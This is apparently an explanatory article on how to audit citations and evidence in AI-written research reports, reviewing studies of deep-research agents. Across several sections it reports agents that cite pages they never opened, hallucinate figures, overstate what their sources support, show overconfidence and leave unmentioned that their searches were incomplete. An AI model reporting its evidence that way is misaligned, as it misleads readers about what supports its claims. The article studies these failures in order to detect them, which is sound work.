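One measure can improve without the report getting better. Deleting the useless citation for passenger numbers would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 60%. Citing every available page after every sentence would raise recall but greatly reduce precision. An auditor therefore needs both measures, and even together they don't rule out that the claim about roadworks is true.

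In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check the citations in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations.

### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues automated the whole procedure in *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026) and applied it to reports by 14 models. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. A program extracted the citations, and a language model judged topic and support.

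For the 11 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were on topic. But the cited page supported the facts less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opened a link and skimmed the page would usually find the right subject and might not check further.

The study's third measure has a misleading name, "factual accuracy". A claim fails if the cited page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the matter uncertain, so GPT-5 Mini's 39% doesn't mean that 61% of its claims were false. The measure is closest to citation precision. The study has no equivalent of recall, so a claim without a citation doesn't count against a model.

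Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links worked and the cited sources were on topic at every depth. The study reports the fall in support as about 42%, the average of a 62-point fall and a 22-point fall. It suggests that the models had too much material to keep track of.

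That is plausible, but the top row may be based on very few citations. The study doesn't give the number at each depth, and 78.6% and 80.0% would match 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5. GPT-5.4's decline is also uneven, with big drops at either end and little change between 10 and 100 calls, while Claude's decline is smaller and steadier.

The number of questions is also unclear. The study reports using 130, but gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 93.3% success rate at producing properly cited reports. No whole number out of 130 gives that percentage, but 28 out of 30 does. The other models' success rates also fit 30 questions.

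### How the method affects the score

The pairing step could account for some of the failures. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues pair it with every uncited sentence before it. If a model writes three sentences and ends with a source that supports only the last one, the audit records one success and two failures, although the link may have been intended only for that last sentence. A model that cites after every sentence avoids this penalty, so differences between models may partly reflect where they put their links. If deeper searches led to longer passages between citations, the rule would also produce some of the decline in the table.

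The software also cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, before the model judged whether they were on topic. The study doesn't specify whether the same limit applied to the fact check. If it did, the audit would have failed correct claims whose evidence was late in a long document, such as on page 40 of a government report.

The model's judgments are harder to assess, because the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of them by hand but published no rate of agreement. If a judge wrongly rejected 20% of supporting citations and wrongly accepted 5% of the rest, a model with 75% supporting citations would score 61% (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25). A stricter or more lenient judge could therefore move every figure in the study by about 14 percentage points.

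All six authors work at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that advises companies on technology. This gives them no obvious reason to favour one AI developer over another, but the paper recommends frameworks like its own as a safeguard.

Comparing the 74.5% from 2023 with the 39–77% from 2026 can't settle whether citations have got worse, because the two audits used different questions, different judges and different ways of pairing sentences with links. The evidence is stronger for a gap between being on topic and supporting the claim, since it appears in all 14 models and in the journalists' findings about ceremonial citations.

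### Citations to the wrong source

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compare each statement with every source the report lists, including those it doesn't cite for that statement. This produces two grids, with statements as rows and sources as columns. One shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it.

In their worked example, a report makes seven citations, four of which match a mark in the support grid, so its precision, which they call "citation accuracy", is 4/7. The grid contains ten marks, so the report has used four of ten possible correct citations. They call this 4/10 "citation thoroughness", which differs from recall because it counts pairs of statements and sources. One of the incorrect citations belongs to a statement that a different source on the list does support. An auditor who opened only the cited page would have recorded the same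 failure as for a statement with no evidence at all.

Another of their measures, "source necessity", conflicts with the fact-checkers' codes. It is the share of listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements, and a low share counts as a fault. But if a report gave two independent sources for every claim, as the second-source test calls for, about half of its sources would count as unnecessary.

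Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. In GPT-5's deep research reports, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support from any listed source. The figure was 54% for Gemini, 75% for YouChat, 90% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode and 97.5% for Perplexity.

Perplexity's result is hard to believe. Its reports averaged about 30 statements, and the audit classed 22.5% of these as relevant. If only 2.5% of the relevant statements had support, there would be about one supported relevant statement in every six reports. Yet the same table shows about six citations per report, 58% of them accurate, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the audit classed as irrelevant. Multiplying averages gives only an estimate, but the discrepancy shouldn't be this large. The paper also reports Gemini's citation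 accuracy as 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

The researchers compared their model judge with people on 100 judgments about support and found a correlation of 0.62. If half the answers were "yes", that would mean agreement on about 81% of them. The software could not read about 15% of the web addresses, because of paywalls or missing pages, and left those sources out. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, which makes Copilot, though the results are not favorable to Copilot.

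### Experts who missed planted errors

Studies usually test an automated judge by comparing it with people, which assumes that the people are right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *DeepFact*. They recruited PhD-level specialists to verify AI research reports on questions the specialists had posed in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the real ones, and made most of the hidden claims by inserting an error into a genuine sentence. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

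Qualified, motivated people working alone judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Because 120 of those claims contained planted errors, the score mostly reflects how often they missed a mistake.

The experts then audited the verdicts of AI agents. When an agent disagreed with the recorded answer, it had to submit evidence, and the expert decided whether to change the answer. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. In the first round, experts switched to an agent's correct verdict on 22.4% of the hidden claims, and a wrong verdict misled them on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the expert and the agent were both wrong, so the error remained. Experts were much better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors unaided, although some of the improvement may come from looking at a claim twice.

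The experts had to decide whether the scientific literature as a whole supported a claim, which can take hours. Judging whether one page supports one sentence is easier, so this result doesn't show that people are bad at citation audits. Huang and colleagues chose the harder task because a citation audit doesn't cover claims without citations and doesn't rule out sources that are outdated or cherry-picked.

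Four older automated checkers, which break text into facts and match them with search snippets, scored between 52.5% and 58.5% on 621 test claims of the same kind. A program that called every claim supported would have scored about 59%. The researchers' own checker, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. However, proposals from this checker and other agents had been used to revise the benchmark's answers, so the benchmark probably favors its way of judging. At the reported $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, checking a 142-statement report would cost about $165.

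### What the agent retrieved and what is true

An auditor can also use the log to check whether the agent ever received evidence for a claim. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this separately from whether the claim is true. The study gave 230 financial questions, taken from real requests, to 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and supplies its tools.

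Their audit checks each claim twice. A claim is *grounded* if the log contains evidence for all of it, such as retrieved text, a tool's output or a calculation from figures in the log. The model's own reasoning and plans don't count as evidence. The auditor then looks for reliable evidence that the claim is true or false, searching outside the log if necessary.

| | Evidence confirms the claim | Evidence refutes it | Evidence doesn't settle it |
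|---|---|---|---|
| **Log supports the claim** | Grounded and true | Grounded but false; the agent repeated a source's mistake | Grounded, truth unknown |
| **Log doesn't support it** | True but ungrounded | Hallucinated | Unverified |

In one case, an agent using the model Kimi K3 wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. The data it had retrieved was correct and implied a fall of about 17%, so the claim was both ungrounded and false. If the agent had instead copied an error from the data provider, the claim would have been grounded but still false, and the remedy would have been a better source.

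True but ungrounded claims are awkward for an auditor. GPT-6 Astra, run on OpenAI's Codex CLI, had a hallucinated claim in only 0.9% of its responses, but 14.8% of its claims were true with nothing in the log to support them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run on a harness called Pi, had hallucinations in 41.7% of responses, but only 1.5% of its claims were true and ungrounded. Someone who just wants correct answers would prefer Astra. A fact-checker's editor would send back Astra's ungrounded claims because the log has no evidence for them, but shouldn't call them false.Labeling every ungrounded claim a hallucination would have made between 43% and 91% of those labels wrong, depending on the system.

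Many of these claims presumably came from the model's training. Claude Opus 5.5 made no recorded tool call in 56.5% of its responses on Codex CLI, compared with 9.6% on Anthropic's Claude Code. In a comparison of three models on three harnesses, the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation in true but ungrounded claims and the model for 8.8%. An audit of a model on one harness may therefore reveal little about how well the model documents its claims on another.

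The automated judge agreed with financial experts on 92% of decisions about grounding and 92% of decisions about truth, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other. Financial claims often contain a number and a date, which probably makes them easier to check than claims about scientific literature. But some systems supplied only partial logs, and a missing entry can make a grounded claim look ungrounded.

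### Finding the step where an error entered

Many research agents consist of several components. One searches and summarises pages, another turns the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the report from the notes. A claim can change or lose its citation at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues trace errors back through the log to the component responsible.

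Researchers start with a faulty sentence in the final report and compare it only with the material given to the component that wrote it. If the material doesn't support the sentence, the component hallucinated. If it does, they check whether the component relied on uncited material, dropped the citations or passed on too few of them. If the component did nothing wrong, they repeat the test on the component that supplied the material. In one chain, a searcher invented a claim, and later components copied it accurately into the report.

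They applied this to three open-source systems.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations. Most of the others were citation mistakes, which are less serious because the evidence may exist even if the citation doesn't lead to it. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identification numbers of its own internal notes, which are useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

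The 84.7% figure probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because the trace works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds. If the note-writing component invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the trace attributes the error only to the orchestrator. In AI-Q, the note-writing component made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences, against 31% for the orchestrator, yet the trace attributed only 15% of the final errors to the note-writing component. Many of its mistakes may never have reached the report, but the trace could have missed others because it stopped at a later mistake.

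The method's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so some individual attributions will be wrong. It still helped identify useful fixes. Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6% on a larger set of questions, and giving it original snippets instead of the notes had almost the same effect. The standard errors are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

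AI-Q's citation precision on those questions was 87.6% before any repair, well above the best score in Onweller and colleagues' audit, which drew on some of the same questions. The two studies differed in both the systems they tested and the methods they used. Hirsch and colleagues had a model match citations to sentences, and they used the page text saved in the log. An acceptance criterion such as "at least 80% of citations must support their claims" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies how to match citations to claims and how to judge whether they support them.

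### Pages cited but never opened

A log can also show how many of its cited sources an agent opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the links in research reports with records of the pages each system had opened. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited, or 19%. For 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the cited pages.

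| System | Cited pages opened | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 74% | A second model reads the page and passes on an extract |
| Sol 5.6 | 28% | Which parts of a page influenced the report |
| Luna 5.6 | 19% | Which parts of a page influenced the report |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | Page content supplied with search results, which is encrypted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | Page content supplied with search results, which is encrypted |
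| Gemini Deep Research | Unknown | All browsing |

Luna mostly worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 100 words. A citation to a page it never opened can still be correct, because the snippet may contain the sentence that supports the claim. But Luna can't have seen any qualification that appeared only outside the snippet, and Singha Roy and colleagues link this reliance on snippets to conclusions that are stronger than the sources allow.

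The Claude figures aren't comparable with Luna's, though they look worse. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could count only separate requests for a full page. The models may have received a good deal of text that was not counted. Even Luna's figure required careful reading of the log, because about three quarters of its page openings were not labelled as such.

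### Repeating the check later

Fact-checkers want a stranger to be able to repeat their work. AI reports make this difficult, partly because the cited pages may have changed or disappeared. Onweller and colleagues list this as a limitation of their audit, which fetched pages after the models had written their reports. A figure removed from a page in between would count against the model.

Repeating the agent's search may not help either. Search engines can rank results differently depending on the date and the user's location, language or account, so an auditor who types the same words in another country might never see the page the agent found.

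Running the agent again can also produce a different report. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one different search term early on can lead to different pages and different conclusions. Developers can sometimes make the random choices repeat by setting a number called a seed, but this won't recreate the run if the search results have changed or the company has updated the model.

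Repeat runs still help measure how stable an answer is. If an agent gives the same death toll in all five runs, the figure probably isn't a random slip, though every run could have relied on the same mistaken news report. Judges' scores can also vary between runs, but when *AgenticFinBench* repeated its scoring three times on the same 100 questions, each system's average score typically varied by only about a quarter of a point out of 100.

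An auditor can check a report without rerunning the agent if the operator saved the evidence from the original run. With a dated copy of each page, the auditor can judge the citation against the text the agent could have seen. Hirsch and colleagues did this with the documents in the log, which also avoided paywalls and differences between programs that extract web text. If the search results were saved, the auditor doesn't have to reproduce a personalised search. The auditor should still open the live page, because a later correction by the publisher may show that the claim is false even though the agent reported its source accurately.

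The copies need protection against tampering. Relotius showed his editors an email he had altered, and an operator under suspicion could likewise alter a saved page. A copy in an independent web archive is better evidence, although these archives often can't store pages behind a paywall. The operator can also publish a digital fingerprint of the log when the agent finishes, so anyone can detect later changes.

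Few developers of research agents publish this much. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for about 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. With the code alone, an outsider can start a new run but can't check the one that produced the published claim.

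Saved records are least helpful for finding evidence that the agent missed. That takes a new search, which may return pages that didn't exist when the agent was working. The auditor therefore has to note when the agent wrote the report and judge its claims as of that date. *AgenticFinBench* likewise interprets words such as "latest" according to when the agent wrote the response.

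## Overstated conclusions, uncertainty and missing evidence

A report's conclusion can overstate the evidence even when every citation is accurate. The fact-checkers' codes give little guidance on this, or on reporting searches that found nothing. For an AI answer, the model's own uncertainty also matters, because the model may have come close to giving a different verdict without any sign of it in the finished text.

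Take an invented claim that a town's new one-way system cut road injuries by 30%, which an AI system rates as true.

| What the explanation may have to disclose | In this example |
|---|---|
| Conflict or weakness in the evidence | The council reports a 30% fall, but a university study of the same streets puts it at 10% after allowing for lighter traffic |
| The model's own uncertainty | The model gave "true" a probability of only 55% |
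| An information gap | Both sources used police records, and nobody has published hospital figures |

Any of these can occur without the others, so an auditor has to check for each one separately. A model that processes both reports but simply relies on the council's might be 95% certain, and that figure would not reveal the conflict between them. A model that misreads a table might be near 50% even when the sources agree perfectly. Without the university study, all the evidence would support one conclusion and the model might be certain, but the hospital figures would still be missing.

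### Scoring overstatement

Singha Roy and colleagues, who found that agents often cite pages they never opened, focused mainly on what they call "smoothing". A report smooths its evidence when it combines several sources into a conclusion that they partly support but that is stronger or broader than they justify together. Their measure, SmoothScore, works in four stages.

1. **Extract the conclusions.** A model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges and conditions intact. Dropping a hedge at this stage would make the report look worse than it is.
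2. **Gather evidence for and against.** One agent goes through every document the report cites, looking for findings that support the conclusion. A second, "skeptic" agent goes through the same documents for findings that limit or contradict it.
3. **Group the evidence by topic.** Findings about the same part of the conclusion go together, whichever side they are on.
4. **Score the conclusion from 1 to 5.** A judge model decides on the smallest repair that would make it match the evidence.

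One report concluded that building AI image systems on discrete image tokens looks more promising than building them around Stable Diffusion. Its sources included the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, Emu3 beats SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, in human evaluation but scores lower on an automated test. An ordinary citation audit would find the human evaluation result and pass the claim, but the skeptic agent found the lower automated score.

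| Score | Smallest repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison or degree of confidence |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The claim about the one-way system would probably score 3, because injuries did fall but the 30% figure needs changing. An auditor can use this repair test without the software. Anyone who objects that a conclusion is too strong has to write the weaker version that the evidence supports, which gives the two sides something specific to argue about.

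Singha Roy and colleagues scored 5,674 conclusions by seven systems on questions from four datasets. They chose open-ended questions that require combining many sources, so the rates don't apply to simple factual questions. The ranges below show each system's lowest and highest results across the datasets.

| System | Mean score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
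| Sol 5.6 (OpenAI) | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| Luna 5.6 (OpenAI) | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Gemini also cited the most documents, which gave the skeptic agent more places to find an objection. That could have inflated Gemini's scores, but probably not by much, because within each system, reports that cited more documents scored hardly any higher than those that cited fewer.

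A more serious weakness is that the judge considers only what the report cites. An answer about the one-way system that cited the council but left out the university study could get a perfect score. An agent could lower its SmoothScore by ignoring inconvenient sources, so an auditor still needs to search separately for contrary evidence.

To compare the scores with human judgment, two of the researchers rated 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within a point of each other on 96%. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with the first rater about as often, at 56% and 93%. But it is fairly easy to be within a point on a five-point scale whose top score is rare. Of the claims that GPT-5 flagged with a score of 3 or more, the first rater scored 38% below 3 and so would not have flagged them.

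GPT-5 also widened the gaps between systems. Its average scores for Luna and Gemini on these claims were 1.33 points apart, compared with 0.75 for the human rater. The ranking seems more reliable, because it stayed the same when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro did the judging, so it doesn't just reflect bias in GPT-5 towards OpenAI's models. But those two judges gave much higher scores overall and matched the human rater exactly on only 19% and 27% of claims. A rule such as "reject anything that scores 3 or more" would therefore reject far more claims under one judge than under another.

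Some of the overstatement is avoidable. The researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again, this time with the full text of the pages they had cited and instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence.

| Claims scoring 3 or more | Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
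| Both | 12% | 25% |

Instructions alone did little for Luna, presumably because it can't include a qualification it hasn't read. The rewritten conclusions were often milder versions of the old ones. One original report on how AI systems can learn new things without losing old knowledge ruled out permanently freezing parts of the network, even though its sources contained evidence that freezing works. The new version listed freezing as one of several options.

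### Tracing a model's uncertainty to its evidence

SmoothScore compares a conclusion with its sources but doesn't measure how certain the model was. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) look in the evidence for what makes the model uncertain. Their method, CLUE, drafted the uncertainty explanations in the 208-person experiment. The model reads a claim with two or three pieces of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral.

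CLUE first measures how undecided the model is. The model assigns a probability *P*(*y*) to each label *y*, and software calculates the entropy:

*u* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*)

With two labels and base-2 logarithms, a model that gives each label a probability of 50% has an entropy of 1, the maximum. At 90% and 10%, the entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.08. The result is the same whichever label has the higher probability, so entropy measures how uncertain the model is but not which label it favors.

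Entropy is also easy to present badly. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 73% of its maximum. Subtracting that from 100% gives a "certainty" of 27% for a verdict with a probability of 70%. This may explain the puzzling figures of around 30% in the 208-person experiment.

CLUE then looks for the passages that affected the model. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. CLUE uses the set of weights that matters most to the answer to pair strongly connected phrases in the claim and the evidence. Another model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model receives the three most important pairs and writes an explanation of how they affected its confidence. In a second version of CLUE, software also steers the model's attention towards those phrases as it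 writes.

The researchers tested whether the explanations matched the model's uncertainty by inserting a random adjective or adverb into the text, measuring how much the entropy changed, and noting whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention the word more often when it changed the entropy than when it didn't, which would give a positive correlation between entropy change and mentions.

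| Method | Correlation, across three models and two datasets |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to explain its uncertainty | −0.13 to −0.03 |
| CLUE | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.02 to 0.10 |

When simply asked for an explanation, the model mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. With CLUE, its explanations mentioned influential words about ten percentage points more often than the rest, a correlation of 0.10. Even with steering, explanations covered at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had supplied.

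Twelve people also ranked explanations from the two versions of CLUE and from the plain request. They put a CLUE explanation first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. Random ranking would have put one first 67% of the time because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so the preference is much weaker than it looks.

People rated the version without steering slightly higher overall, though the steered version was more faithful. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility to readers and practical usefulness as separate qualities. A ranking exercise mostly measures plausibility.

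Auditors can't run CLUE on most commercial chatbots because it needs access to the model's attention weights. CLUE also explains only uncertainty caused by conflicting evidence, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence and gaps in the model's knowledge can also make a model uncertain.

### What "70% sure" leaves out

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70 are correct, but the percentage doesn't show which answers are wrong or why. For the one-way system, "70% sure" could reflect the disagreement between the council and the university, the missing hospital figures or a misread table. A reader given only the number wouldn't know whether to open the university study or call the hospital, which is why the fact-checkers who complained about bare percentages asked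 for a reason.

Perfect calibration wouldn't solve this problem, and current models are often far from it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10% of them. The selection method probably explains some of the gap, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick those where its estimates are too high.

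Khaitan and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and the model scored 0.35. If it had stated 10% for every conjecture, it would have scored about 0.09 and been almost perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would not have shown which conjectures were easier.

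Calibration varies by model and task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence did not predict correctness for five of six models. An auditor who wants to use a model's confidence figure therefore needs calibration results for that model on similar questions.

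### How much detail to show

A single percentage doesn't show which parts of an answer are doubtful, so marking those parts seems a natural alternative. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) with 192 people, who each saw AI answers to eight hard medical questions. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the answer's links or search the web before deciding.

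| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Opened links | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 34% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.09 | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 73% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.16 | 65% |

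More detailed displays didn't make people more careful. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. Scores for each reasoning step made people less confident in their own answers but also less likely to check them. None of the displays clearly changed how often people were right.

The groups differed in more than the level of detail. Those who saw scores for reasoning steps also saw a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, and the diagram might have seemed a good enough substitute for checking. The figures for opening links are also doubtful. According to figures elsewhere in the paper, the same group opened links for 12% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, which can't average 32%. The figures for web searches are consistent.

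People who notice a doubtful passage may still need help deciding what to do about it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns the doubtful parts of a long answer into a ranked list, with a reason for each doubt and suggestions for dealing with it. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence markings did. The sample is small, but the design is close to what fact-checkers requested.

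### Testing whether a model notices missing evidence

A text doesn't show what evidence is missing, so researchers often remove some deliberately. For *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues deleted part of the evidence that settled a claim and tested whether fact-checking models could detect when the remaining evidence was insufficient. One claim was that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005. A sentence dating his discovery to 1935 refutes this, but the same sentence without the date doesn't. Some deletions leave enough evidence to settle the claim, so people judged whether what remained was sufficient.

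The models detected a gap 63% of the time when the missing part was a date, but only 21% of the time when it was an adverb or similar modifier. Training may have led them to associate claims with dates without capturing how much can depend on a word such as "partly".

Those models are now very old, and later ones read much better, but they still don't reliably decline to answer when they should. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) found that the leading models of the time did well when the supplied text contained the answer, but often gave a wrong answer when it didn't. According to *EARS* (2026), a later benchmark, AbstentionBench, showed that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should decline. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to training aimed at benchmark performance. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model can score higher by guessing.

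A test can also have the opposite flaw and reward a model that declines everything. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) avoids this by pairing each unsolvable puzzle with a solvable one that contains one more example. To do well on these pairs, a model has to notice what the extra example contributes.

Fact-checking systems can fail by withholding a verdict when the evidence is sufficient. For *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues had a small open model check 293 claims against evidence that was easy to find. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to give a verdict on 15 of those, and on the other 18 it reached a verdict that the software's validation rules overturned.

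One claim was that Labor Day can't honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found a sentence that contradicted this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule checked for a supporting passage, found none and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A reader would conclude that the evidence was missing and might waste time looking for it, but could learn from the log that the system had already found the right sentence.

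The wording of a conversation can also change whether a model declines. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the model Gemma declined 32 percentage points less often after a confident earlier statement from the assistant, with neutral evidence in both cases. The model gpt-oss declined 41 points more often when a user insisted on a claim. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the user was asking for confirmation and the study counted "I can't confirm this" as declining. Even so, an auditor who sees "the evidence is insufficient" should read the earlier messages as well as the evidence.

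### Why "not found" needs the search

An answer that reports finding nothing has to include where the system looked. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The system receives the same list of titles each time, and none matches.

| What the list is | Justified answer |
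|---|---|
| The top 20 results of a keyword search | Unknown |
| The official index of papers in the main track | Unknown |
| The official index for the whole conference | No |

"Not found" justifies "no" only if the evidence completely covers the scope of the question. The main-track index is complete, but the question also covers the other tracks, so finding nothing in the index does not justify "no".

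Min and colleagues found that models from three families often answered "no" when they should have answered "unknown", especially when the text only implied that a list was partial. Changing the instructions reduced this error but tended to make the models answer "unknown" more often when the list was complete.

An auditor can apply the same rule to a log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires any claim that something is absent to cover only the source checked, so a search with no matches or a truncated document can't justify a broader claim. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) adds that a system should distinguish a lookup that found nothing from one that failed or returned an outdated record. For example, a hospital database timing out isn't evidence that there were few injuries.

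Agents often don't tell readers that their search may have missed evidence. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant document in collections where the correct list was known. The agents classified documents well when given a small sample, but missed many relevant ones when they had to search. Two OpenAI models running on Codex found 63% and 70% of the relevant documents on average. Their answers rarely mentioned that the search might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82%, but used far more computing.

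These rates show how weak "not found" can be as evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a report on hospital injuries exists, and the agent would find it 63% of the time if it did. If the agent finds nothing, the chance that the report exists falls from 50% to 27%, which is a useful reduction but still far from zero. On the open web nobody knows the agent's success rate, so the reader has to judge a failed search by the search terms, the sites and the dates.

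A fact-checker who can't find a hospital's figures can phone the hospital. The press office might supply the number or explain that nobody has counted, and either reply is new evidence. A model with a search tool can find only what is already online. Even an agent with an email account would usually finish its answer before the hospital replied, and officials may not feel obliged to answer a machine. An AI system can still tell the reader which websites it searched, when and with which terms, and that the hospital's records office probably has the figures, so the reader can ask for them.

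## Citations the model may not have used

An AI answer can cite a page that supports its claim even if the model didn't use the page to produce that claim. Neither citation precision nor careful reading can reveal this, because the sentence and the link would be the same either way. To test for it, researchers have changed the documents and rerun the model to see whether the citation or the answer changes.

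### Planting words in another passage

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would cite a passage just because it contained a few words of the answer. Their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, is the conference version of the one that defined a faithful citation. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents, and gave it questions from real users with five Wikipedia passages for each.

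1. The model answers the question and cites some of the passages.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens (words or parts of words), and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the phrase reappears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

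In one example, the researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It correctly named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added his name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where it made no sense. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 55% (290 of 525) for passages it had already cited for something else, and 57% (273 of 476) for passages it had judged relevant but hadn't cited.

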